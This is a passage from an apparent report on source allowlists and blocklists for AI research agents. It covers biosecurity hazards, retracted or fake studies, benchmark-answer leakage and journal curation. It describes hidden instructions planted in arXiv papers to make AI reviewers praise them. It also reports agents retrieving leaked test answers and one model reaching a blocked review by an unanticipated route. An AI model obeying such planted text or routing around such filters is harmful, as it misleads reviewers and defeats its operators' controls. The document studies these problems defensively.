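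More recent arguments concern agents that use specialised software as well as papers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an agent and a biological design tool may together create risks that neither poses to the same degree alone. The forum, an industry body for AI developers, based the brief on conversations with experts. *From capability uplift to capability governance* also points to what emerges when people combine data, models and other components. Both make reasonable arguments about where to look for risks, but neither measures how often combining harmless papers produces something dangerous.

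One of the forum's concerns is that an agent might use published papers to approximate a tool whose makers have restricted access to it. This concern has some experimental support. SecureBio gave GPT-5.6 Sol the papers describing published biological AI tools and asked it to rebuild them, and its versions recovered 82% of the originals' performance on average. An operator who blocks a tool's website but approves the journal that describes it may therefore still let an agent build a partial substitute.

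Nobody seems to have publicly shown an agent assembling a serious biological hazard entirely from harmless papers. This is limited reassurance, because anyone who managed it would have a good reason not to publish. For now, operators should probably treat this as a real possibility that nobody has measured. The problem applies equally to allowlists and blocklists.

### Retracted papers and false preprints

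A respected publisher can also be wrong. *The Lancet* took 12 years to retract Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper suggesting a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. In 2020 it retracted a large study of hydroxychloroquine for Covid-19 within two weeks of publication, after the company that supplied the data would not let independent reviewers examine it. An agent restricted to leading medical journals could have read either paper before it was retracted.

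An agent may use a retracted paper without noticing the retraction. The journal's page normally carries a warning, but a copy in a university repository or an abstract in a search index may not. In 2025 *MIT Technology Review* tried several AI research tools and found that they cited retracted papers without mentioning the retractions. The risk grows with the number of papers an agent uses. If one paper in 500 has been retracted and the agent picks papers without regard to retraction status, an answer based on 40 papers has about an 8% chance of including at least one retracted paper.

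Retractions are fairly easy to handle, because public databases list them and software can check a paper's DOI against the list before the agent uses the paper. A false study that nobody has caught is harder to screen out. In November 2020 the preprint server Research Square posted a trial that reported dramatic benefits from ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, for people with Covid-19. A student found copied text and serious inconsistencies in the data, and the server withdrew the paper in July 2021.

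By then, journals had published meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many trials) that included it. One team later retracted its analysis and published a new version, in which the apparent effect on survival disappeared once the team left out trials at high risk of bias. Excluding preprint servers would have kept the original study away from the agent, but not the published analyses that relied on it.

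Preprint servers are still worth approving for many subjects, especially new ones. An operator can reduce the risk by having the agent label preprints in its answers and look for a later journal version. These steps won't catch a convincing fake, but the labels show readers which claims have had less scrutiny.

### Instructions hidden in papers

In July 2025 *Nikkei* reported finding hidden instructions in 17 arXiv papers, whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions were for AI systems to give the paper a good review or leave out its weaknesses. The authors had hidden them from human readers with white text or tiny type, apparently hoping to influence peer reviewers who pasted papers into chatbots.

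The seventeen papers *Nikkei* found are a tiny fraction of the millions on the server, though it may have missed others. The instructions were also mild for prompt injections. A research agent that obeyed one would overrate a paper, which is bad for a literature review but much less serious than leaking a password. The instructions matter because they were on a site most scientists would approve without hesitation.

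Current models usually ignore such instructions. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, false evidence misled them far more often, so a fabricated study on an approved server is probably the greater danger. An allowlist's protection against planted evidence depends largely on the assumption that attackers cannot put pages on well-established sites.

An approved repository can contain planted text if it accepts open uploads. An attacker can upload a report to Zenodo and get a DOI for it, which makes the report look like part of the scientific record. arXiv is somewhat better protected because it has moderators and asks many new authors for an endorsement, but it doesn't peer-review papers. An operator who uses an allowlist mainly to block planted text should leave open repositories off it, or have a person fetch individual files.

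### How much hazard remains

Supporters of allowlists can reasonably reply that these hazards are small compared with those on the open web, and easier to deal with. If an operator learns that a paper is dangerous or false, they can use the agent's records to find which answers used it, and can remove it from a fixed collection without changing the rest.

Removing hazardous papers one by one reduces coverage very little. If one paper in 10,000 were seriously hazardous (an invented figure), a collection of 45 million papers, the size of OpenScholar's, would contain 4,500 of them. Removing them all would leave 99.99% of the collection.

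Finding the 4,500 hazardous papers is the difficult part. If a classifier caught every one but also flagged 1% of harmless papers, it would produce about 450,000 false alarms, or 100 for each real hazard. If the operator deleted everything it flagged without review, 99% of the collection would remain, but most of the false alarms would probably be in virology and toxicology, so the operator would repeat on purpose what happened to Zephyr's virology.

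Traceability also helps more with some hazards than with others. If a paper is retracted, the operator can find the affected answers and correct them. Traceability helps less with hazardous technical content, because a user who has learned a protocol will still know it after the operator traces the source. If the hazard comes from combining harmless papers, the record would look like ordinary research, and an investigator would need to know the user's goal to recognize the hazard.

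The reply is therefore strongest for agents with a narrow job. A collection of diabetes guidelines and trials is unlikely to contain much that would help an attacker, and someone could check it properly. But an agent for infectious-disease researchers needs the papers most likely to be dual-use, and its operator can't remove the hazard by choosing better publishers. For that agent, the allowlist mainly protects against bad evidence and planted text, and the operator needs another safeguard against hazardous content, such as checks on the text the agent retrieves.

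### Restricting new data at its source

Some researchers want to control the most hazardous material before it reaches any website. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, and a *Science* article from the same year, by an overlapping group, argues for governing biological data. Both focus mainly on data that people could use to train biological AI models, such as models that generate proteins. These controls would also affect research agents, because the data would no longer be freely downloadable.

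| Level | Data covered | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| 1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on traits such as host range, for viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | People with accredited identities |
| 3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility, for viruses likely to infect humans | People with approval for a particular use |
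| 4 | Data on more dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | People who have passed screening in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would run their code inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer that holds the data. Only results that pass a check can leave. English researchers already study health records this way through OpenSAFELY. In the H5N1 dispute, the journals published everything partly because there was no working way to share details selectively. Trusted research environments could provide one, though Bloomfield and colleagues admit that they are expensive and would need public money to be practical for small laboratories.

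The proposal has some experimental support. ESM3, a protein model, did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its developers left viral proteins out of its training data. Evo 2, a genome model, did poorly on tasks involving human viruses after its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes. But when some of the researchers behind the proposal trained Evo 2 further on sequences from human viruses, it got better at predicting ones it had not seen. Developers can therefore limit a model by withholding data, but others can undo the limit if the data is freely available, which is a good argument for controlling the data itself.

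More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where scientists agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that critics warn restrictions could slow science and international collaboration, and notes that the World Health Organization considers shared pathogen genomes crucial for detecting and responding to epidemics. Some experts also doubt that withholding pathogen data would do much to limit dangerous capabilities, because design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data.

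Bloomfield and colleagues concede part of that last point. In setting their levels, they assume that a model needs data on what viruses do, as well as their genetic sequences, to acquire the most worrying abilities. Several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they say the framework would need revision if models can generalise well from sequences. They call their examples preliminary and want an independent board to write precise rules, with guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal, so that scientists don't have to guess what a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" means.

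The biggest limitation for someone choosing a research agent's sources is that the rules would cover only newly created data. The 2001 and 2012 papers would stay where they are, as would everything in Li and colleagues' hazardous set. A future paper could describe a restricted dataset in prose, and the agent could read the description on the journal's website. The levels would mostly help with databases. For instance, if an operator approved the domain that hosts GenBank, the agent could still read the sequences already there but would presumably need permission for new ones from many viruses.

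Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing can save lives. This exception is sensible, and it would have to take effect quickly to work. But as Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out, nobody can recall high-risk data once it is on the open web. Data released during an outbreak would remain available afterward, probably in databases that a careful operator would approve.

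## What a blocklist lets through

An operator who relies on a blocklist needs to know how much harmful material the agent can still reach, but almost nobody publishes that figure. OpenAI reported how often its deep research agent gave unsafe answers, but not how many harmful pages it could open despite the blocklist. Producing such a figure would be awkward because someone would have to collect dangerous pages, send an agent to look for them, and then decide how much of the result was safe to publish.

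Test answers are easier to study because leaking them doesn't endanger anyone, so evaluators can publish their results. Many of the tests that researchers use to compare AI models are online along with their answers, and an agent with web access can find the answers during a test. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It makes the scores unreliable, so some evaluators block the pages that hold answers, or at least count how often agents reach them.

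### Test answers as a stand-in for dangerous text

This evidence is indirect and probably exaggerates the problem in some ways. Students and exam-preparation companies copy test questions freely, while many websites remove instructions for making weapons. An agent taking a test is also looking for the answer, often by searching for the exact words of the question, whereas an agent asked about diabetes has no reason to look for a dangerous protocol. The comparison fits better when the user is deliberately trying to find such a protocol.

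In other ways the evidence is too reassuring. Evaluators can search for copies because they know exactly what they want to hide, down to the title of an article or the wording of a question. An operator worried about dangerous biology doesn't have that information. A dangerous method is also just as useful when paraphrased, and a paraphrase is much harder to detect than a copied exam question.

Even this kind of leakage gets little attention in published results. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, audited 38 documents that report or describe tests of AI models. In 21 of them, the model could obtain answers during the test, and only one of the 21 fully explained how the evaluators had dealt with this. The figure is rough, because the two people who coded the documents often disagreed about whether the problem could arise. Angulo and colleagues argue that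 evaluators have to check every run, since a test may leak answers to one agent but not to another that searches differently.

### A blocklist from the early days of MMLU

An older measurement concerns training data, which developers collect in bulk from the web before a model answers any questions. The first release of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, came with a list of web addresses for developers to exclude from that data.

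Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) checked how well that list worked in *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*. They searched the web for each question together with its correct answer, then looked for the matching pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers train on. They found close matches for 4,077 of 13,987 questions, or 29%.

The blocklist would have avoided only 1.5% of those cases, or about 60 questions. Blocking every listed domain in full would have avoided 21%, or about 860, but would also have blocked everything else on those sites. Even then, more than 3,200 questions would still have been in the archive.

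Li and colleagues explain that the listed links soon expired while the content spread to other sites. A list written once could not include these later copies. The same method had found only 8.7% of the questions in pages from 2017 to 2020.

The researchers found a different pattern for HellaSwag, a test of common sense that draws on the how-to site WikiHow. Most of its leaked questions appeared on a few domains. The researchers suggest that blocking those domains could remove much of the leakage, but they did not measure how much.

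These figures don't predict what an agent's blocklist would miss, because a training crawl takes in pages indiscriminately, while an agent sees a handful of search results chosen to match its query. But the MMLU list failed because links expire and people copy text, and both problems should also affect an agent's blocklist.

### Solutions to hacking exercises

OpenAI's tests of deep research show how much leaked answers can help an agent that does its own searches. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable computer system and find hidden text, the "flag". OpenAI used more than 100 public exercises, some of which had solutions online. It then recalculated the success rates after excluding runs in which the agent had found hints or solutions.

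| Level of exercise | Success in all runs | Success without runs that found hints or solutions |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 62.9% | 59.1% |
| College | 56.8% | 39% |
| Professional | 29.6% | 17.7% |

With those runs removed, the agent did about as well as it did with no web access, so almost all of its gain from browsing came from other people's solutions.

OpenAI does not say how many runs it removed, but the table implies a minimum. If the rates are simple averages over runs, about 29% of the college-level runs and 14% of the professional ones found something useful, assuming every removed run had succeeded. The shares would be higher if some had failed.

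Removing a run afterwards is different from blocking a page, because a blocked agent would have kept working and might have solved the exercise honestly or found another copy of the solution. OpenAI said it was investing in blocking sites that contain answers, but gave no results. Its figures therefore describe the problem but not how much of it a blocklist would solve.

The US standards agency NIST found a much lower rate in its own tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, agents succeeded by using answers from the internet in at least 0.3% of runs. NIST identified three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models, which included several from Anthropic and DeepSeek. Deep research is a version of o3 that OpenAI optimized for browsing, which may explain much of the difference. A blocklist could do well in a test with an agent that rarely searches and still fail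 with one that searches better.

### Medical exam questions

Two 2026 studies provide more recent evidence about health research. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 6,803 questions from six tests to Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose searches and page visits researchers can inspect. They counted an answer as leaked if the agent retrieved a page with both the original question and the correct answer.

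| Test | Year | Questions | Answer leaked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 | 24% |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 2021 | 544 | 42 | 8% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 | 3% |
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 | 3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (biology and chemistry) | 2025 | 149 | 3 | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 | 1% |

MedMCQA accounts for 82% of the leaks. Its questions come from Indian medical entrance exams, which preparation sites and forums reproduce widely. MedQA is older but leaked far less to this agent, so age alone doesn't explain the difference. The true leak counts are probably somewhat higher, since the automatic detector caught only 83% of the leaks in a sample that people also checked.

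On the MedMCQA questions with leaked answers, the agent was right about 95% of the time, against 87% for the whole test. How much leakage raised the overall scores is less clear. Wang and colleagues give a maximum of 4 percentage points, for Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its score on those with no suspicious web address in the search results. The questions without suspicious addresses may simply have been harder. The exam's three leaked answers could have added at most 2 points.

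The study used a list of address patterns to flag suspicious search results. The list included GitHub, flashcard sites and any address containing words such as "quiz" or "test". At least one pattern matched during 3,280 of the questions, and the agent went on to find a leaked answer for 618 of them. The study did not test a blocklist, but blocking every matching address would have interfered with more than five questions for every leak prevented. It would also have cut the agent off from GitHub, where many scientists keep their code.

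Wang and colleagues also tested three commercial agents on 100 MedQA questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of them, Step Deep Research for 9 and Valyu for none. Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could hardly have changed its result. Finding a page adds little when the model can already give the information on it, whether that is a test answer or hazardous knowledge.

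Valyu appears to search a restricted set of sources, including PubMed, which would explain why it found no exam pages. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test written from PubMed abstracts, it found most of the answers (the paper gives the share as 78% in one place and 65% in another). Restricting the sources worked very well at keeping out material from elsewhere but badly at keeping out material within them, a weakness that hazardous papers in approved journals also expose.

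### Blocking articles instead of sites

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, measured the effect of blocking the answers. They used 268 recent reviews from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, which pools the evidence on medical questions. They turned each review's objectives into a question and asked eight models and agents to write a conclusion, with and without a filter that hid the review.

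Each conclusion received an F1 score from 0 to 1. The score combines the share of the agent's statements that the Cochrane review supported with the share of the review's conclusions that the agent covered, and it is high only when both shares are high.

The filter did much more than block a list of domains. It removed search results from Cochrane's own sites, results with "Cochrane" or the review's title in their headings, and anything published after the review. It also withheld pages whose text contained "Cochrane" or the title.

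With the filter on, scores fell for all eight systems, by 0.020 to 0.172. OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the best of them, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337. Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped from 0.382 to 0.297, about the same as its score with no search (0.291). The instructions told the agents not to use Cochrane reviews, but the filter still acted on 50% to 82% of Google searches by the systems that used Google regularly, so asking an agent to avoid a source is a poor substitute for blocking it.

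Scores may have fallen partly because the agents lost legitimate evidence. The date rule also removed genuine new studies, and a useful paper could be excluded for citing a Cochrane review. The scores therefore can't show exactly how much of each agent's performance came from copying.

To test the filter, Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand, 75 that it had removed and 75 that it had let through. The filter had removed every copy of the Cochrane reviews in the sample. Five of the removed items were harmless, and two of the items it let through revealed a review's conclusions indirectly, as a news report might.

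The filter's reported 97% catch rate for leaks comes from a sample in which half the items had been filtered. In real use, only about a fifth of o3-deep-research's requests were filtered. Adjusting for this lowers the catch rate to roughly 90%, though that estimate is very uncertain because it is based on two misses. One model outside the main eight also reached a blocked review by a route that the researchers had not anticipated and have since closed.

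Two agents from Perplexity could not use this filter because they search through the company's own system. For these agents, Jung and colleagues wrote a separate blocklist of up to 20 addresses for each question and excluded anything published after the review. They blocked Cochrane's own domains but otherwise listed individual articles, because blocking all of PubMed to hide one review would have removed much of the evidence the agents needed.

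The blocklists were based on where answers had already leaked. For sonar-deep-research, the list for each question contained the 18 addresses the main filter had removed most often when three other models answered that question, plus two Cochrane domains. For sonar-reasoning-pro, which was cheaper to run, each question was repeated and the addresses of new leaks were added until no new leaks appeared or the list was full.

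The score of sonar-reasoning-pro fell from 0.392 to 0.220, the largest drop of any system. On a subset of 100 questions, the score of sonar-deep-research fell from 0.351 to 0.237. A short, precise blocklist can therefore probably make a big difference while leaving PubMed open. But the date limit may have caused some of the drop. Jung and colleagues describe this version as a best effort and do not report how many leaks got past it.

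An operator would find this hard to do on a large scale. Each list protected one known review, and a single list covering the 100 questions given to sonar-deep-research could need 1,802 entries, far more than the 100 that OpenAI's search tool accepts. The method is more practical for a few notorious papers. The operator could search for each one repeatedly, list every copy that turned up and check again every few months.

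Blocking a document also doesn't block the evidence behind it. An agent that can't open a Cochrane review can still read many of the trials the review summarises and reach some of the same conclusions. Newer models may be better at this. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter on, although on a different set of 185 reviews. If a dangerous review article draws on ten open papers, blocking the review may only slow a capable agent down.

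### Copies and missed pages

A blocklist is weakest when content is widely copied and stronger when it sits in few places. A simple calculation shows how quickly copies add up. Suppose a document has k copies, and the blocklist catches each one with probability p. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one copy remains open is

1 − p^k

An open copy only matters if the agent finds it. If the agent finds each open copy with probability f, the chance that it reads the document is

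1 − (1 − (1 − p)f)^k

The table assumes, using invented numbers, that the blocklist catches 90% of copies and that the agent finds each open copy 20% of the time.

| Copies online | At least one stays open | Agent finds an open copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% |
| 30 | 96% | 45% |

An agent will be closer to the middle column if its user is determined to find the document, as is often true of agents searching for test answers, and closer to the right-hand column, or below it, if it is doing ordinary research.

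Hazardous material may be on one site or copied across many. A specialised data file may exist on a single site, where one blocklist entry could block it. A well-known paper may be on the publisher's site, in PubMed Central and in several university repositories, and later papers may repeat its methods in different words. An extremist manual may start on one site, but supporters can upload it again whenever someone takes it down.

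An operator can estimate how much a blocklist lets through without handling dangerous text by testing it on harmless documents that have spread in a similar way, such as old methods papers from the same journals. The operator blocks every copy they can find in an hour, then asks the agent questions that only those documents answer. If the agent answers 12 out of 20 correctly with search on and only 2 with search off, it can probably still reach about half of the documents.

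## The work of choosing and maintaining approved sources

Someone has to choose the sources on an allowlist and keep checking that they belong there. The best evidence on how hard this is comes from academic publishing, where librarians, companies and charities have kept lists of good and bad journals since the 2000s. The lists of bad journals mostly cover predatory ones, which charge authors to publish but don't provide the peer review they advertise.

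### Journals on both kinds of list

*Blacklists and Whitelists To Tackle Predatory Publishing* (Strinzel, Severin and colleagues, 2019) compared two lists of suspected predatory journals with two lists of approved ones. The librarian Jeffrey Beall started the best-known list of suspected journals and took it down in 2017, probably because of lawsuits from publishers on it. An anonymous academic now maintains a version of it. The company Cabells sells one list of each kind. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ) is a free index of approved open-access journals.

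The researchers downloaded the lists in December 2018 and split their published rules into 198 criteria. They counted a criterion as easy to verify if someone could check it in one place without using judgement.

| List | Journals | Publishers | Criteria | Easy to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beall's list (suspects) | 1,404 | 1,205 | 57 | 31% |
| Cabells (suspects) | 10,671 | 473 | 63 | 35% |
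| Cabells (approved) | 11,057 | 2,446 | 38 | 47% |
| DOAJ (approved) | 12,357 | 5,638 | 40 | 77% |

Seventy-two journals and 42 publishers appeared on both an approved list and a blocklist. Cabells later told the researchers that its blocklist had contained errors, and Strinzel and colleagues' correction (2022) reduces the totals to 61 and 37. The researchers couldn't repeat the comparison with newer data because its price had risen tenfold.

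Sixty-one is a small number compared with the roughly 22,000 journals on the two approved lists. The lists differed far more in what they left out, and only 980 journals appeared on both. This is partly because the DOAJ excludes subscription journals, which made up most of Cabells' approved list. But Cabells had also approved roughly 2,200 fully open-access journals, and the DOAJ listed fewer than half of them. A journal missing from a good list is therefore not necessarily a bad journal.

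The lists of suspect journals focused mainly on business practices, such as spam emails and false addresses. The approved lists gave more weight to published policies, which are easier to check but easier to fake. Only 23 of the 198 criteria concerned peer review, and more than half of those required subjective judgement. When the journalist John Bohannon sent deliberately flawed papers to 304 open-access journals in 2013, over half accepted them, and some of the publishers he tested were in the DOAJ.

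A later comparison is more favourable to approved lists. *Citations and metrics of journals discontinued from Scopus for publication concerns* (2020) covers 317 journals that Scopus, a large citation database, had dropped. Beall's list included 77% of them or their publishers, but Cabells' list of suspects included only 23%. Among approved lists, the DOAJ still included 9 of the journals and had removed 61, while Cabells' included 5. Either approved list would have excluded nearly all of the dropped journals, but also thousands of sound ones.

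Switching lists can also change the results substantially from one year's check to the next. *Identifying publications in questionable journals in the context of performance-based research funding* describes yearly checks of a Flemish database of research publications. One check, using Beall's lists, flagged 185 journals and 501 publications. The next, using Cabells' list, flagged 65 journals and 91 publications, although nine of the ten publication years it covered were also in the previous check.

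### How MEDLINE and the DOAJ decide

The US National Library of Medicine chooses the journals for MEDLINE, the main indexed part of PubMed. A journal can apply after it has published for 12 months and produced at least 40 peer-reviewed articles, according to the library's *MEDLINE Application and Evaluation Process*. At an initial screening, the library rejects applications with obvious, widespread problems.

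At least two outside consultants, usually a scientist and a medical librarian, then review each remaining journal, mostly by reading articles from the past two years. The library's *Journal Selection for MEDLINE* suggests questions for them, such as whether the data support the conclusions and whether the editors know the subject. It describes the decision as an overall judgement made without a fixed checklist.

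Until 2025, a committee of fifteen scientists and librarians advised the library. *MEDLINE*, a health sciences librarian's blog post (eagledawg, 2025), compares the library's descriptions of the process before and after the committee ended. The new description no longer names the library's director, or anyone else, as the person who makes the final decision. An operator who adopts MEDLINE's choices has no say in such changes and may not hear about them.

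The DOAJ handles many more applications. A staff member or trained volunteer reviews each one, and a managing editor decides whether to accept it, as two DOAJ staff members explain in *DOAJ's Role in Supporting Trust in Scholarly Journals* (Shen and Ball, 2024). Journals must have a proper peer-review process and clear copyright and licensing terms, among other things. In 2024, DOAJ had 13 editorial staff and 113 volunteer and associate editors, according to its *Annual Highlights* (2025).

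| | MEDLINE | DOAJ |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Year to September 2025 | 2024 |
| Applications | 145 evaluated | 8,298 received |
| Accepted | 11 (8%) | 1,901 (23%) |
| Appeals | Only over factual errors in the review, within 60 days | An appeals committee considers extra evidence |

MEDLINE's figures come from the library's *MEDLINE Journal Selection Statistics*. According to that page, the library evaluated fewer applications in 2025 because it was changing the process. In 2024, 37 of 269 journals (14%) passed. The DOAJ's rate has been steadier. UkrINTEI's *DOAJ*, a Ukrainian summary of the directory's 2025 report, states that about a quarter of nearly 9,000 applications succeeded. Many journals fix the problems the DOAJ identifies and apply again, so a rejection is often not final.

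Both indexes also remove journals. In 2016 the DOAJ dropped about 3,300 that had not reapplied after it tightened its criteria. In 2024 it carried out 473 investigations, and 70% led to a ban of at least one year. The National Library of Medicine re-evaluates a MEDLINE journal if someone raises verifiable concerns about its quality or if it changes significantly, for example by getting a new owner. According to the library's *MEDLINE Policies*, re-evaluation typically takes 7 to 10 months, removal is final, and a removed journal must wait two years to reapply.

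Approving PubMed's domain gives an agent access to papers from journals outside MEDLINE as well as those MEDLINE has selected. Twenty of the 317 journals that Scopus dropped had articles in PubMed, and Kwon reports researchers' worries about this in *Academics Raise Concerns About Predatory Journals on PubMed*. PubMed has a filter for MEDLINE articles, but a domain list can't force an agent to use it.

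### Approved journals that lose their place

*Unveiling the Predators* (Šamárek and Martinek, 2025) reports that Clarivate removed 86 journals from the main collection of Web of Science in 2023. One was the *International Journal of Environmental Research and Public Health*, from the large open-access publisher MDPI. The DOAJ excluded the journal two months later over suspected editorial misconduct by MDPI.

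The delisting affected research already under way. *Guidance for systematic reviews in journal author instructions*, a study of 168 journals, had already sampled this journal and two others when Clarivate removed them. The researchers kept all three because nobody had flagged them when the sample was drawn. An operator would similarly have to decide whether to keep answers its agent had already written using a journal that was later delisted.

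Removing the journal from an agent's allowlist might also be difficult. MDPI publishes hundreds of journals at mdpi.com, so deleting that entry would exclude all of them, and keeping it would leave the delisted journal available. Anthropic's tools don't accept a blocklist alongside an allowlist, so the operator couldn't keep mdpi.com and block only that journal. Most search tools filter by domain, so an operator that wants to enforce an academic index's decision about one journal may need its own software to check each paper's ISSN, the number that identifies its journal.

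When maintainers delist a journal, they still have to decide what to do with its older papers. Clarivate's *Editorial policies, category change requests, and appeals process* explains that the company stops indexing a journal's new papers during a re-evaluation and adds them later if the journal passes. In the most serious cases, Clarivate may delete papers it has already indexed. MEDLINE also holds back new papers, so an agent that relied on it could miss most of a year's work from a journal that turned out to be fine.

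### Building a list

Suppose a university group that studies air pollution and asthma wants its own allowlist. It first defines the scope by writing down the questions the agent should answer, the languages and types of source it needs, and the hazards the list should exclude.

The group can nominate sources from the reference lists of recent reviews and from the databases its members already use. It should also ask colleagues in other countries, because people tend to nominate the journals they already read.

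For each source, a curator reads a sample of the content and finds out who can post there. A journal may share a domain with a conference site that has no peer review. If outsiders can post text without review, as on Zenodo, the curator has to decide whether the rest of the site is worth the risk.

The curator then tests access with the agent, since a page that opens in a browser may block automated access. Sites also disappear. Crawford's *Gold/Diamond Open Access 2026*, published in April 2026, reports a first check of 22,416 DOAJ journals. The websites of 1,732 (8%) were unavailable or unworkable, and another 737 had malware warnings or security certificate problems. Some of these sites may have been working again by the time of a second test.

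The group should record the date, the reviewer and the reason for every decision, including refusals. Otherwise the next curator will have to repeat the work or guess why a source is missing. The group also needs a date for re-reviewing each source and a way to notice removals between reviews. The DOAJ helps by publishing lists of the journals it adds and removes.

Finally, someone has to answer requests for additions. A scientist with a deadline who has to wait three weeks for an answer will probably use another tool with no restrictions, but a curator who approves everything the same afternoon provides little scrutiny.

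### An illustrative cost estimate

The following estimate uses invented workloads for illustration. It assumes that the group considers 600 sources, approves 400 and receives five requests a week, and that staff time costs £50 an hour including overheads.

| Work | Assumption | First year, hours | Each later year, hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define scope | One week | 40 | 0 |
| Nominate | 600 sources, 6 minutes each | 60 | 0 |
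| Check content and uploads | 600 sources, 1.5 hours each | 900 | 0 |
| Test access | 400 sources, 15 minutes each | 100 | 100 |
| Record reasons | 600 sources, 6 minutes each | 60 | 0 |
| Review again | 400 sources, 30 minutes each | 0 | 200 |
| Handle requests | 260 requests, 1.5 hours each | 390 | 390 |
| Total | | 1,550 | 690 |

The list would cost £77,500 in the first year and £34,500 in each later year. The work would take most of a full-time job at first, then a little under two days a week. After the first year, requests for new sources take more time than all the other work combined, so the cost depends heavily on how often the agent's users make them.

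An hour and a half per source seems reasonable, judging by the DOAJ's figures. Its quality team averaged 1.8 hours per investigation in 2024, though those were suspicious cases. IS4OA's *DOAJ income and expenses 2013-2023* (2025) puts staff costs for 2024 at £606,564, or £73 per application, which would pay for about an hour and a half at £50 an hour. This is only a rough check, because the staff do other work and volunteers do a lot of the reviewing. If two experts each spent four hours on every source, the initial check alone would cost £240,000.

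*Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) describes a free tool that can reduce the tedious work of checking sources by looking up every journal in a bibliography on several lists at once. The tool shows where the lists conflict and returns "unknown" when it has too little evidence. Florath has not yet published a full test of its accuracy.

Automated judgements are less dependable than automated lookups. The University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1000 questionable scientific journals* (2025) describes an AI system trained on journals that the DOAJ had accepted or removed. Researchers built it because people were struggling to keep up with the number of questionable journals. In a test on 15,191 journals, it flagged 1,437, of which 345 were false alarms, and missed about 1,780 problem journals, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect predatory journals*.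 On those figures, 24% of its flags were wrong and it missed 62% of the questionable journals. An older tool did much worse, labelling 44 of 50 prestigious journals listed by the *Financial Times* as suspected predatory journals.

### Who loses out

Many sensible rules are hardest on small and new journals. A society that publishes ten articles a year would need four years to reach MEDLINE's minimum of 40, which a large publisher can meet easily. MEDLINE accepts journals in any language but requires English titles and abstracts for their peer-reviewed articles, which costs a journal money if its authors don't write English.

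The DOAJ limits the share of articles by a journal's own editors and reviewers, because a high share can indicate favouritism. In a small field, however, the editors and reviewers may be most of the researchers. Shen and Ball acknowledge that this rule is hard for many new journals to meet. They also report that the DOAJ dropped a rule against journals made up entirely of special issues after long-established humanities journals objected that it would exclude them.

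Journals in poorer countries often have less chance of appearing on an approved list. *Discoverability of African Journals by Google Scholar and Inclusion in Scopus* reports that only 9% of 418 African open-access journals were in the DOAJ. The study doesn't show how many had applied, so rejection may explain only part of the gap. Most of the African journals studied also had publishers that didn't belong to the Committee on Publication Ethics, and membership counts in a journal's favor under Cabells' approval criteria. Critics of Beall's list similarly complained that it could wrongly label a new journal as fraudulent because its publisher couldn't afford such memberships.

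Florath warns that an "unknown" result for a regional journal in Portuguese, Arabic or Indonesian probably reflects a gap in the lists, not the quality of the journal. An allowlist blocks any journal marked "unknown". An agent asked about asthma in Lagos might then rely on studies from London, even if a Nigerian medical society has published better local data.

If many research agents use the same index, the disadvantage could grow. Scientists would see fewer papers from unlisted journals and cite them less, which would make it harder for those journals to build the reputation that reviewers look for. Nobody seems to have measured this effect. An operator can reduce the harm by adding regional indexes and giving researchers from the affected countries a say in what to approve.

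### Adopting an existing index

Most operators don't need to judge hundreds of journals themselves. The DOAJ lists more than 22,000 journals from 140 countries in 91 languages, far more than a laboratory could review, and anyone can use it for free. It spent £987,068 in 2024, about £46 for each journal it listed. Governments and research funders already rely on it. An operator who mainly wants good evidence would probably do much better to adopt an index and spend staff time on the gaps than to start from nothing.

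This doesn't work for hazardous technical content, because these indexes assess whether a journal publishes sound research and follows proper practices. According to PKP, a project that makes journal-publishing software, the DOAJ's application form covers peer review, plagiarism checks, fees and licences. It has no question about how editors handle dual-use research. MEDLINE's published questions cover ethics approval and informed consent but not misuse.

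MEDLINE's reviewers consider whether a paper describes its methods fully enough for someone to repeat the experiment. This is good scientific practice, but a biosecurity reviewer might want to remove those same details. The US biosecurity board initially wanted to keep parts of the two bird flu papers out of print because they could have helped someone repeat the experiments.

An operator who wanted to screen for such details would have to check individual papers instead of journals. If the 400 approved sources were all journals that each published 200 papers a year, and a specialist spent five minutes on each paper, checking the new papers would take about 6,700 hours a year. That is nearly ten times the work of maintaining the list, and it doesn't include papers the journals have already published.

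## Arrangements between the two

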